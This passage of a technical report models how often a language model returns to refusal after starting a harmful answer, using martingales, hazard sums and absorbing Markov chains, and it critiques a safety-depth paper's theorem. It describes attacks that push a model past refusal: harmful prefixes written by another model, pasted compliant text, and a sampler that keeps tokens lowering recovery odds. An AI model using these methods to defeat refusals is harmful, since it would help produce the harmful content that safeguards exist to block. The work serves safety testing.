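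where *C* is the same for all chains. If refusals had a stationary probability of 2%, the factor 1/π(A) would be 50. But the paper gives no value for *C*, and nobody has a useful estimate of the last term for a full-sized model. One could try to get an estimate from the mixing time, but the only general bound on that for a language model is the one that exceeds 10^4,700 tokens.

Suppose all these problems were solved, and someone proved that a model's mean hitting time for refusal was at most 400 tokens from any prefix. The chance of a wait longer than 500 tokens could then be at most 400/500, or 80%, because a larger chance would push the mean above 400. An answer that always ran for another 500 tokens would therefore have at least a 20% chance of recovery. The argument would guarantee nothing if the proven limit on the mean were 500 tokens or more, or if the limit were still 400 but the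 model could finish the harmful answer after 300 tokens.

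## Results that hold however large the state space is

The theorems about mixing need a stationary distribution, and an answer ends long before the model gets near one. Other results in probability need only the model's next-token probabilities and a rule for recognizing refusal. They hold for any number of prefixes, so a tester can use them without building a reduced chain. They limit how the recovery probability can change as the model writes, but they don't give its value for a particular prefix.

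### The recovery probability is a martingale

Each new token can change the recovery probability. A compliant sentence may lower it, and the word "However" may raise it. As long as the model samples its own tokens, the recovery probability is a martingale, which is a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

Suppose that the recovery probability is 20% and that the next token is "However" with probability 0.10. That token would raise the recovery probability to 65%, and any other token would lower it to 15%. The average after the next token is

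0.10 × 65% + 0.90 × 15% = 20%

The figures must average out this way because the current recovery probability is an average over everything the model could write next. The same is true of the two-ending chain. One step later, its recovery probability is 1 if the answer has recovered, 0 if it has run to completion and still *h* if it is in progress, and these values average to *h*.

Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains martingales through betting. If a ticket pays $1 when the model recovers, and the recovery probability is 20%, a fair price for the ticket is 20 cents. No plan for buying and selling at fair prices makes or loses money on average, as long as the plan doesn't depend on tokens the model has yet to write. Aldous calls this the "conservation of fairness". For example, the average recovery probability at the end of the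 model's next sentence equals the recovery probability now, if we count recovered answers as 100% and completed ones as 0%.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves the same result for harm. If each finished answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, the expected score given the text so far is a martingale. Young uses this to study why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

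These proofs assume that the program draws tokens with the stated probabilities. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, tested this assumption on eight Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. At each step, they took the difference between the token drawn and the probabilities the model had assigned, and added it to a running total. The average squared size of the total was within 3% of the theoretical predictions. This result supports the assumption, although the experiment did not involve refusals.

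### A low recovery probability seldom becomes high

If a harmful prefix has a recovery probability of 5%, that probability will climb to 50% in at most 10% of continuations. This follows from the maximal inequality. For a starting probability *p* and a higher value *x*,

chance of ever reaching *x* ≤ *p* / *x*

The ticket gives a short proof. Suppose you buy one as soon as the price reaches 50 cents or more, and then keep it. The model recovers in only 5% of continuations, so your average payout is at most 5 cents. Because the price is fair, your average spending is also at most 5 cents. Each purchase costs at least 50 cents, so you buy a ticket in at most 10% of continuations.

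Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, derive a similar limit for the cases that end in failure. The chance that one of these ever reached *x* is at most

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*) / *x*

With *p* = 5% and *x* = 50%, this bound is 5.3%, so at most about one in 19 of the answers that never recover had at least a 50% chance of recovering at any point.

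Both limits are exact only if the recovery probability never jumps over *x*. In a language model, it can jump a long way. It might stay at 5% until the model writes "I can't help with that", and then go almost straight to 100%. Then only the 5% of continuations that recover ever reach 50%. The share that reaches 50% is never below 5%, because every continuation that recovers eventually reaches 100%, and never above the limit of 10%.

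The inequality also limits how often a high recovery probability falls sharply. If it starts at 90%, the chance of failure starts at 10%. For the recovery probability to drop to 20%, the chance of failure has to rise to 80%, which happens in at most 0.10 / 0.80 = 12.5% of continuations.

There is also a limit on how many later tokens can make a large difference. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for robot control, includes a standard result about the probability *P* that a task will succeed. The squares of all future changes in *P* add up, on average, to *P* × (1 − *P*). For a recovery probability of 5%, this is 0.0475. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, so on average fewer than five later tokens can change the recovery probability by at least that much, however long the answer is.

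These limits can expose bad estimates. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner applied theirs to ESPN's live win probabilities for American football and basketball. In 1,832 NFL games, the eventual losers' highest win probabilities were broadly in line with the theory. In 8,261 NBA games, peaks that should occur at most 5% of the time occurred 7% of the time. The forecasts may have changed too much in response to events in the game, although flaws in the published data could also explain the excess. A tester could check a tool that estimates the recovery probability at every token in a similar way. If its estimates started at 5% and reached 50% in a quarter of continuations, at least some of them would be wrong.

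### Recovery can fall with depth through selection alone

Suppose that the recovery probability starts at 40%, and that 30% of continuations have recovered by token 25. The average over all continuations is still 40%, and the recovered ones count as 100%, so the rest average

(0.40 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 14%

Whenever some answers recover, the average chance of recovery among the rest falls, because the average no longer includes the recovered answers, which count as 100%. This calculation holds even if the model doesn't become more committed to the harmful answer as it writes.

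The other 70% include any answers that have ended without recovery, which count as 0%. If 20% of all continuations had ended this way by token 25, the 50% still in progress would average 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%. In the two-ending chain, removing the recovered answers lowers the average exactly as much as removing those that ended without recovery raises it, so the recovery probability of answers still in progress stays the same.

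The recovery hazard can also fall through selection. Suppose 40% of continuations are hesitant, with a recovery hazard of 5% at every token, and 60% are committed, with a hazard of 0.1%. No continuation changes kind, and we ignore completion. The average hazard still falls steeply, because hesitant continuations tend to recover sooner, so committed ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

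| Further tokens written | Hesitant share of unrecovered answers | Average recovery hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 16% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Differences among prompts have the same effect when a tester pools answers to many requests. The same kind of selection occurs when a program speeds up text generation by drafting several tokens ahead, which a model then accepts or rejects in order. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) defines the hazard of rejection at each position as an average that gives more weight to drafts likely to survive to that position.

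A tester can check for selection by taking the answers that were still unrecovered at token 100 and estimating how likely the model was to refuse at token 10. If refusal was already unlikely then, selection explains much of the decline. If refusal was likely then and became less likely later, the added harmful text probably contributed to the decline.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that models refused less often at greater depths. The 14% calculation doesn't apply directly to their results because a different model wrote the harmful prefixes, so the tested models had no chance to recover before the prefixes ended.

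### Changing the text or the sampling breaks the martingale

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that computing the token probabilities and selecting a token from them are separate steps. If someone changes the selection rule partway through an answer, the recovery probability calculated under the old rule no longer has to equal its expected value after the next token.

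Take the prefix from which "However" has a 10% chance of coming next. Suppose that an attacker's program draws two candidate tokens independently and keeps the one that leaves the lower recovery probability. "However" now appears only if both draws produce it, which has a chance of 1%. The average after the next token is

0.01 × 65% + 0.99 × 15% = 15.5%

which is 4.5 percentage points below the starting value. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026), which is about choosing among possible continuations, uses a theorem that splits a process like this one into a martingale and a predictable trend. The attacker's program creates a downward trend. A program that kept the safer candidate would create an upward one, and a recovery probability of 5% could then reach 50% in far more than 10% of answers.

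If the selection rule stays fixed, the recovery probability calculated under that rule is a new martingale, so a tester has to estimate it with the rule in use. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* notes that even a recovery probability of zero guarantees failure only "under that continuation law". A refusal may therefore become possible if the rule changes.

Inserting text also breaks the martingale property, because the model did not sample the inserted tokens. If a user pastes in 25 tokens of compliant text, the recovery probability can jump to any value. Once the model resumes sampling, the recovery probability is a martingale again, starting from the new value.

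### Adding up the hazards

Suppose now that the recovery hazard depends only on the position in the text, and call it *h_t* at token *t*. If we ignore completion, the model avoids recovery for *n* tokens only if it avoids it at each one, so

chance of recovery = 1 − (1 − *h_1*) × (1 − *h_2*) × … × (1 − *h_n*)

With a constant hazard of 0.001 per token, the chance of recovery within 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999^500 = 39%. If the hazard stays the same but the model also has a 0.002 chance of completing the answer at each token, the chance of recovery falls to 26%, because the model may complete the answer first.

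A falling hazard can limit the chance of eventual recovery. If the hazard at token *t* is 0.05 × 0.95^t, it starts just below 5% and shrinks by a twentieth at each token. The chance of recovery within 100 tokens is 61.6%, and it never exceeds 61.8% however long the text runs.

The chance of recovery is at most *S*, the sum of the hazards. It is at least 1 − e^(−*S*), because 1 − *h* is never greater than e^(−*h*). For the constant hazard, *S* is 0.5 over 500 tokens, which gives a minimum of 39%. For the falling hazard, *S* approaches 0.95 and the minimum approaches 61%.

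In endless text, the model is certain to recover eventually if the hazards add up to infinity or if any one of them is 100%. Otherwise, it has some chance of never recovering. Du and colleagues prove this for the stop token, and the same mathematics applies to refusal. Recovery can therefore be certain even when the hazard shrinks toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

With a hazard of 0.01/*t*, for example, the sum of the hazards grows without limit, so recovery is eventually certain. But the chance of recovery within 500 tokens is only 6.6%, and it takes about 7 × 10^29 tokens to reach 50%. A hazard of 0.05 × 0.95^*t* leaves a 38% chance of never recovering, but it makes recovery far more likely within the length of a real answer.

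In a real model, the hazard depends on the text's content as well as its length. The product formula still gives the exact chance of recovery if *h_t* is the average hazard among answers that have not recovered before token *t*. Using the starting average for every token can give a badly wrong estimate. In the example with hesitant and committed answers, the starting average of 2.1% gives an 88% chance of recovery within 100 tokens, but the true chance is 45%.

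A version of the test also applies to individual answers. The lecture notes *Extended Borel–Cantelli II, Polya's Urn, Martingales* cover a theorem about a sequence of events, where the chance of each is calculated from what has happened so far. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen if these chances add up to infinity, and only finitely many happen if the sum is finite. A first recovery can happen only once, so, with probability 1, an endless answer avoids it only if the hazards along that answer have a finite sum. If the hazards would add up to infinity along every unrecovered answer, the model eventually recovers with probability 1.

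### A minimum chance from every prefix

A tester may not know the hazards but may have reason to believe that they never fall too low. Suppose that every unrecovered prefix the model can reach has at least a 5% chance of recovery within the next 50 tokens. A 500-token continuation contains ten blocks of 50. At the start of each block, the answer has either recovered or reached another prefix with at least a 5% chance, so the chance of recovery over the whole continuation is at least

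1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

The minimum may depend on the length of the prefix but not on its content. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook, presents the corresponding result for the stop token.

The 40% figure assumes that no answer ends early. If half of the unrecovered answers ended after each block, the guarantee would fall to 9.5%. The 5% minimum also can't realistically hold for every prefix when answers can end, because a harmful answer that lacks only its final period has almost no chance of recovering first.

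The minimum is hard to establish because it must hold for every prefix, and a 5% average is not enough. Suppose the model is certain to recover within 50 tokens from 5% of prefixes and never recovers from the other 95%. The average chance is 5%, but all the answers that could recover have done so after the first block. The chance of recovery over 500 tokens is therefore 5%, not the 40% that a 5% minimum would guarantee.

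Testing can't cover every prefix either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible continuations of 50 tokens. A tester can sample only a tiny fraction of them and could miss the exceptions if they are rare.

Du and colleagues argue that a transformer's stop token always keeps a fixed minimum probability, and their argument applies to every other token too. Under plain sampling, any particular refusal sentence therefore has a positive minimum probability from every prefix. The same reasoning shows that a monkey hitting random keys forever will almost surely type the complete works of Shakespeare, an example used in *martingales and the optional stopping theorem* (2014). But if the minimum were one in a million per token, a ten-token refusal would have a guaranteed probability of only 10^−60, and the guaranteed probability of recovery over 500 tokens would be about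 5 × 10^−59.

A few exceptions do little damage if the model seldom reaches them by itself. Suppose that at the start of each block, at most 1% of all continuations are unrecovered and have less than a 5% chance of recovery in that block. If a share *u* of continuations is unrecovered at that point, the share still unrecovered at the end of the block is at most

0.95 × *u* + 0.05 × 0.01

Over ten blocks, this lowers the guarantee only from 40.1% to 39.7%.

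Young defines a model as recoverable to a given depth if the next token has at least a set chance of beginning a recovery after almost every prefix from a chosen distribution of adversarial text. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero probability in that distribution. An attacker who takes prefixes from a different distribution could still find an exception and force the model to start from it.

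## Computing recovery with a small absorbing chain

A reduced chain gives an actual value for the recovery probability, unlike the results for large state spaces. A tester sorts prefixes into a few groups and estimates how often answers move from one group to another. A short matrix calculation then gives the recovery probability from each group and the average time until the answer ends. The calculation is exact for the small chain, but it applies to the language model only if the groups behave like the states of a Markov chain.

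### A chain with five states

Take a model that has started to comply with a harmful request, and check its answer every 25 tokens. At each check, the answer is in one of five states:

- **Early:** the answer complies but contains little harmful detail.
- **Deep:** the answer is giving harmful detail.
- **Wavering:** the answer has raised a doubt or a warning but has not refused.
- **Refusal:** the model has recovered.
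- **Completion:** the answer has ended without recovery.

The table gives the chance of each move over the next 25 tokens. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

| From | Early | Deep | Wavering | Refusal | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Deep | 0 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wavering | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |

Refusal and completion are absorbing, and the other three states are transient, meaning that the chain can leave them. LibreTexts calls a chain absorbing only if every state can lead to an absorbing one, possibly in several steps. This chain meets that condition. For example, an early answer can't reach completion at the next check, but it can get there through the deep state.

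We can find the recovery probabilities in the same way as for the two-ending chain, with one equation per transient state. Let *e*, *d* and *w* be the recovery probabilities from early, deep and wavering:

*e* = 0.50*e* + 0.30*d* + 0.10*w* + 0.10

*d* = 0.85*d* + 0.03*w*

*w* = 0.40*d* + 0.20*w* + 0.40

The third equation gives *w* = 0.5*d* + 0.5. Putting this into the second gives *d* = 0.015/0.135, or 11%. Then *w* is 56% and *e* is 38%.

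### The fundamental matrix

With more states, it is easier to let a computer solve all the equations together. A Dartmouth lecture puts the transient states first, which splits the table into two blocks. *Q* contains the moves among transient states, and *R* contains the moves into the endings:

```
      0.50  0.30  0.10            0.10  0
Q  =  0     0.85  0.03      R  =  0     0.12
      0     0.40  0.20            0.40  0
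```

Multiplying *Q* by itself gives the chances of being in each transient state after two blocks of text, and *Q*^*n* gives the chances after *n* blocks. Adding these up over all *n* gives the average number of blocks that the answer spends in each state:

*N* = *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + …

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It counts the starting state as the first visit.

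There is no need to add up infinitely many matrices. As *Absorption and Reward* shows, multiplying the sum by *Q* just removes its first term, so *QN* = *N* − *I* and therefore

*N* = (*I* − *Q*)^(−1)

This is the fundamental matrix. In the two-ending chain, *Q* was the single number 0.90, and *N* was 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 steps.

The sum is finite because an absorbing chain is certain to reach an ending, so the entries of *Q*^*n* shrink to zero. If deep answers stayed deep with probability 1, deep would itself be an absorbing state, and the inverse would not exist. For the five-state chain, *N* is:

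| Starting state | Blocks in early | Blocks in deep | Blocks in wavering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.00 | 5.19 | 0.44 |
| Deep | 0 | 7.41 | 0.28 |
| Wavering | 0 | 3.70 | 1.39 |

### The chance and timing of each ending

Each block that the answer spends in a state gives it another chance to end from there. Multiplying the average number of blocks in each state by the chance of refusal from that state, and adding up the results, gives the recovery probability. From early, it is

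2.00 × 0.10 + 5.19 × 0 + 0.44 × 0.40 = 38%

About 20 of these 38 percentage points come from answers that go directly from early to refusal, and the other 18 come from answers that waver first. The matrix product *NR* gives the probability of each ending from each starting state. The row sums of *N*, written *N***1**, give the average number of blocks until the answer ends from each starting state.

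| Starting state | Recovery | Completion | Average blocks until an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 38% | 62% | 7.6 |
| Deep | 11% | 89% | 7.7 |
| Wavering | 56% | 44% | 5.1 |

Answers that start in the early state last about as long as those that start in the deep state, but they are more than three times as likely to recover. For a set of prefixes that is 60% early, 30% deep and 10% wavering, the recovery probability is 32%.

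The average of 7.6 blocks, or about 190 tokens, covers both endings. From early, answers that recover take 4.2 blocks on average, and answers that run to completion take 9.7. In the two-ending chain, these two averages were equal. The average for answers that recover is the sum of the entries in the starting state's row of *N*, each weighted by the recovery probability of the state visited, divided by the recovery probability of the starting state.

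The same weighting shows how much harmful detail comes before a refusal. Answers that start early and later recover contain an average of 1.5 deep blocks, or about 38 tokens. Those that run to completion contain an average of 7.4, or about 185 tokens. A tester who cares about detail rather than length can therefore count only the deep blocks.

Four blocks (100 tokens) after an early start, 28% of answers have recovered, 15% have run to completion, and 57% are still in progress. Only 38% ever recover, so about three quarters of recoveries happen in those first 100 tokens. The recovery hazard among answers still in progress is 10% in each of the first two blocks but only 2% in the eighth. It falls through selection, because a growing share of the remaining answers are deep.

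### Which entry matters most

A tester has to estimate every entry in the table, so it helps to know which errors would affect the result most. In the next table, each listed move becomes one percentage point more likely. The chances in each row must add up to 100%, so staying in the same state becomes one point less likely to compensate.

| Move that becomes 1 point more likely | Change in recovery from early | Change in recovery from deep |
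|---|---|---|
| Early to refusal | +1.2 points | none |
| Early to deep | −0.5 | none |
| Deep to wavering | +2.2 | +3.2 |
| Deep to completion | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Wavering to refusal | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Of the moves that are possible in this chain, the one from deep to wavering matters most. Its effect on recovery from early is roughly the average number of blocks spent in deep, multiplied by how much the recovery probability rises when an answer goes from deep to wavering:

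5.19 × (56% − 11%) × 0.01 = 2.3 percentage points

This is slightly more than the exact value of 2.2, because the change also shortens the time spent in deep. The effect is large because answers spend most of their time in deep and are much more likely to return to refusal once they waver. The chance of refusing once an answer wavers matters much less, because the average answer spends less than half a block wavering.

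The chance of moving from deep to wavering is only 3%, so an error of a few points is easy to make. If it were 6%, the chance of recovery from deep would be 20% instead of 11%. The zeros in the table also need checking. If the model went directly from deep to refusal in 1% of blocks, the chance of recovery would rise to 17% from deep and 42% from early.

The ranking can change when errors are proportional. Halving the chance of moving from the deep state to the wavering state lowers the probability of recovery from the early state to 34%, while halving the chance of refusing directly from the early state lowers it to 31%.

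### A Markov chain for safety depth

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, apply the same matrices to safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had found that this training mostly affects the start of an answer, and Kao, Yu and colleagues wanted to know how far into the answer its effect should extend. They define safety depth as the position in an answer at which the model refuses.

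Their formula gives the chance of reaching harmful text from text that is not yet harmful:

chance of reaching harm = **p**₀ (*I* − *Q*)^(−1) *Q*_harm **1**

The row vector **p**₀ gives the probability of each starting state, *Q* contains the probabilities of moving between harmless states that can lead to harm, and *Q*_harm contains the probabilities of moving from those states to harmful ones. This is the *NR* calculation with harm as the target. Kao and colleagues call a model safely aligned if the resulting probability of harm is below a small threshold for every possible start.

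Whether we can use the formula to estimate recovery depends on what counts as a harmful state. If only a finished harmful answer counts, the five-state chain gives a 62% chance of reaching harm from the early state and 89% from the deep state, so the chances of recovery are 38% and 11%. If any harmful text counts, a model that has begun to comply has already reached harm, and the formula doesn't apply.

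Kao and colleagues also assume that refusal is absorbing, so after refusing, the model either stops or stays in a state from which it can't produce harm. Real models sometimes resume a harmful answer after refusing. The main theorem, however, initially allows the chain to leave the refusal state, and is meant to show that training can make that state nearly absorbing. A refusal state is δ-absorbing if the chance of staying there is within δ of 1 and the chance of each move out is at most δ.

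They represent fine-tuning as a series of changes to the transition matrix. After *t* training steps, the matrix is

*Q*_*t* = *Q*_0 + α × γ^*t* × *B*

Here *Q*_0 is the whole matrix before training, α is a learning rate, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *B* is a matrix that raises the chance of staying in refusal and lowers the chances of leaving. The theorem states that refusal becomes δ-absorbing if α is large enough and if the number of training steps *T* satisfies

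*T* > log(δ(1 − γ)) / log(γ) − 1

The paper's example has two states, refusal and one other. Before training, the chain stays in refusal with probability 0.7 and leaves it with probability 0.3. From the other state, it moves to refusal with probability 0.2 and stays where it is with probability 0.8. *B* adds to the 0.7 and subtracts from the 0.3. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires 65 training steps and an α above 0.08, and the paper uses α = 0.081.

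### Problems in the proof

The formula for *Q*_*t* and the proof describe different processes. In the formula, each change replaces the one before it, and the changes shrink, so the matrix drifts back to where it started. The proof adds all the changes together, which produces impossible probabilities in the example. Kao and colleagues deal with this by setting negative entries to zero and then dividing each row by its total. The three versions give very different results at step 65:

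| Calculation | Chance of staying in refusal | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as stated | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sum used in the proof | 1.51 | −0.51 |
| Sum with negative entries removed and rows rescaled | 1 | 0 |

Only the last version gives the intended result, and the rescaling is in a remark and an appendix, not in the theorem or its proof.

The proof works without rescaling if α has exactly the right value, which is 0.03 in this example. The changes then add up to 0.3, the gap between 0.7 and 1, and the chance of staying in refusal is 0.9997 at step 65. But the theorem requires α to be above 0.08.

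We could repair the theorem by requiring the changes to add up to the difference between the present refusal row and an absorbing one. With more than two states, *B* would have to reduce each probability of leaving refusal in proportion to its present value. The conclusion would then be correct, but only because we chose *B* to produce it, and we still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning changes a language model this way. Kao and colleagues point out that the rows of a real model's matrix don't change independently, because they all depend on the same network parameters.

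### Staying in refusal and getting there

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not describe recovery. In the two-state example, the chance of moving from the other state to refusal is 0.2 both before and after training, because *B* does not change that row. The average wait for a refusal therefore stays at five steps. Training raises the long-run share of time spent in refusal from 40% to 100% only by preventing the model from leaving refusal.

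The example also has no completion state, so the chain is certain to reach refusal eventually, with or without training. Suppose we add one, so that at each step the other state has a 0.2 chance of moving to refusal, a 0.1 chance of moving to completion, and a 0.7 chance of staying put. The chance of reaching refusal before completion is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, and making refusal absorbing doesn't change it.

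For their safety guarantee, Kao and colleagues reason in an appendix that if refusal is δ-absorbing, the chance of harm is roughly proportional to δ. The five-state chain is a counterexample. Its refusal state is perfectly absorbing, so δ is zero, but 62% of answers that start in the early state still run to completion. To make harm unlikely, training would also have to change the transition probabilities out of the early, deep and wavering states.

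The theorem doesn't identify a depth in the text, either. *T* counts training steps, not tokens. A corollary defines the best safety depth as the highest-numbered refusal state that meets the conditions on α and *T*, but a state's number has no defined relation to a position in an answer.

In the paper's example for this corollary, the chain has two refusal states. State 1 requires α above 0.06 and state 2 requires α above 0.08, so with α = 0.075 the best depth is 1. Swapping the labels would change the best depth to 2 without changing the chain. The corollary would then wrongly guarantee that the relabeled state 1 meets the conditions, because its proof relies on lower-numbered states never requiring a larger α than higher-numbered ones.

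The thresholds are also much stricter than necessary. The chance of moving from state 2 to each of the other states is only 0.1. With the paper's rescaling, α = 0.075 is more than enough to reduce these chances to zero by the 70 training steps in the example. Both states therefore become absorbing, and the calculated limit on depth comes from a loose bound.

Kao and colleagues also propose cyclic augmentation, which rotates the position of the refusal in the training examples. They represent this by rotating the rows and columns of *B* at each step. In their three-state example, the result after three steps is:

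| From | Refusal | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

After this training, refusal is absorbing, but so is state 1. State 2 can lead only to state 1, so the chance of reaching refusal from either state is zero. Before training, states 1 and 2 could move directly to refusal, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 per step. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes non-refusal states absorbing, and recommend using few examples and stopping as early as possible. They describe the risk as a loss of usefulness, but absorbing non-refusal states also reduce safety when a model has started a harmful answer.

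### Experiments on simulated chains and language models

Kao and colleagues first simulated a chain with four states, one of them refusal. Over 50 updates, the chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01. They set γ to 1, which the theorem doesn't allow because its formula for *T* would then divide by log(1), which is zero. The simulation also measured how often the chain left refusal, not how often it reached it.

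They then fine-tuned Gemma, Phi-2 and Qwen 2.5, three language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters each. The training set had 100 harmful instructions, with answers from a Llama model without safety training. They added "I cannot" at the beginning of the answer (shallow), at the seventh position (deep) or at regular intervals throughout (cyclic). They tested the models on 330 other harmful instructions and used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to score the results from 0 (completely unsafe) to 1 (completely safe).

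| Model | No safety training | Shallow | Deep | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Phi-2 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Cyclic training had the highest average score for all three models, and for Gemma it scored highest in each of the 11 categories of harm. This is some evidence that the position of refusals in the training data matters. But a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of answers were safe. It also doesn't mean that the model recovered from 61% of harmful prefixes, because the models answered without a harmful prefix, and Kao and colleagues did not record whether an answer began to comply and then returned to refusing.

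The scores may also overstate the gain from cyclic training. A model that learns to scatter "I cannot" through its answers might receive safer scores from a small judge even if the harmful instructions continue in between. The paper reports no comparison with human readers. The cyclic examples also conflict with the assumption that refusal is absorbing, since an answer that refuses repeatedly must continue after refusing.

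The experiments don't test the Markov model, because Kao and colleagues never estimated a transition matrix from a language model. Higher scores after training are compatible with the theorem, but one would expect training on refusals to raise scores even without the theorem. A direct test would be to estimate the matrix before and after training and check whether the recovery probabilities computed from it match how often the language model returns to refusal.

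### Combining several models

Kao and colleagues also argue that a larger ensemble, meaning more models working together, can make up for shallower safety training in each one. Let *W* be the number of models and ε the highest acceptable chance of harm from the ensemble. They give a limit on each model's own chance of harm under three rules:

- If the ensemble is harmful whenever any model is, the limit is ε/*W*.
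- If the ensemble is harmful when the average harm score reaches a threshold τ, the limit is ετ.
- If the ensemble is harmful when most of its models are, the limit is 1/2 − √(ln(1/ε) / (2*W*)).

The first rule makes larger ensembles harder to keep safe. If ε is 10%, a single model can be harmful at most 10% of the time, but each model in an ensemble of five can be harmful at most 2% of the time. Kao and colleagues present this as a lighter training burden, although each model must meet a standard five times as strict. Under the second rule, the limit doesn't depend on the number of models, and it is stricter than ε because τ is below 1.

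Of the three, only majority voting benefits from adding models, and only if their failures are independent. With 100 independent models, each could answer harmfully 39% of the time and the majority answer would still be harmful at most 10% of the time. If all 100 failed on the same requests, the majority answer would be harmful 39% of the time. Models with similar training data probably share many failures.

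The majority formula is too conservative to be very useful for small ensembles. With five models, it limits each model's chance of harm to 2%, while an exact calculation for independent models gives a limit of about 25%. With three models, its limit is negative, so it provides no guarantee.

In a simulation, Kao and colleagues trained five chains to a target of 0.02 each and combined their probabilities of leaving refusal by taking the maximum, mean or median. All three combined values stayed below 0.1, as they must if each chain is near its target.

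The paper also compares an ensemble of three shallowly trained language models with the deeply trained Qwen model. The ensemble's safety scores clustered between 0.9 and 1.0. These scores are hard to reconcile with the shallow models' own averages of 0.42 to 0.45. Averaging the three models' scores would give about 0.43, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The NeurIPS 2025 version is retitled *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*. Its abstract reports that cyclic augmentation improved safety scores across six language models, compared with three in the preprint, and presents ensembles as a way to use extra computation when a model answers. The abstract still describes the work as the first theoretical result on identifying the optimal safety depth. It does not mention a correction to the theorem or a transition matrix estimated from a language model. This report's criticisms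 of the proof concern the preprint.

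## Estimating recovery from a real model

The five-state chain used invented probabilities. A tester can estimate real ones by having the model continue a harmful prefix many times and counting how many answers return to refusal. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can also trace the most likely continuations and add up their probabilities, though only for the next few tokens.

### Sampling continuations

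The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the prefix, the sampling settings, the refusal rule and the length limit.
2. Have the model continue the prefix many times, with fresh random draws each time.
3. For each continuation, record which ending came first and when.
4. For each block of text, divide the number of answers that recovered in it by the number still in progress when it began. This is the recovery hazard for that block.

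Suppose a tester samples 1,000 continuations of one prefix and checks them every 100 tokens. Half come from a pilot run with a limit of 200 tokens, and the other half run until they end.

| Tokens | In progress at start | Recovered | Completed | Cut off by the limit | Recovery hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 101–200 | 900 | 27 | 153 | 360 | 3.0% |
| 201–300 | 360 | 9 | 117 | 0 | 2.5% |
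| 301–400 | 234 | 5 | 229 | 0 | 2.1% |

The pilot run measured how often answers recover in the first 200 tokens, but not what happens later. Answers that hadn't recovered when the tester stopped watching are censored. The analysis should count each of them up to the last token observed and leave it out after that.

This gives the cumulative incidence, which is the chance that an answer has recovered by a given point when other endings compete with recovery. For each block, the tester multiplies the share of answers that get that far by the recovery hazard, and then adds up the results:

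1.00 × 0.060 + 0.90 × 0.030 + 0.72 × 0.025 + 0.468 × 0.021 = 11.5%

The shares of answers still in progress also come from the table. For example, 72% are still in progress after 200 tokens. The tester kept watching 360 of these, and 234 lasted another 100 tokens, so the share at 300 tokens is 0.72 × 234/360 = 0.468.

Simpler methods give different answers from the same data:

| Method | Estimated recovery probability |
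|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | 11.5% |
| Count cut-off answers as failures | 10.1% |
| Drop cut-off answers | 15.8% |
| Treat completed answers as if they had been cut off | 13.0% |

The cumulative incidence is correct only if the cut-off is unrelated to how the answer would have continued. A token limit chosen in advance meets this condition, but a safety filter doesn't.

If every answer has the same limit, the cumulative incidence is the share of answers that recovered before the limit, and no formula can determine what would have happened afterward. If all 1,000 continuations had stopped at 200 tokens, the tester would know that 8.7% had recovered and 72% were still in progress, so the recovery probability could be anywhere from 8.7% to 80.7%.

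### How many samples rare recovery needs

If a model recovers with probability *p*, a tester who samples *n* continuations has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing no recoveries. The tester needs about 3/*p* continuations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about five times as many for a useful estimate of *p*.

| Recovery probability | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one recovery | Samples to estimate it to within half its value |
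|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 140 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 15,000 |

The last column is for a 95% confidence interval. At a recovery probability of 0.1%, 15,000 continuations only narrow the estimate to between about 0.05% and 0.15%. At 500 tokens each, those continuations total 7.5 million tokens for a single prefix.

The same rule works in reverse. If none of 300 continuations recovers, the true recovery probability could still be about 1%.

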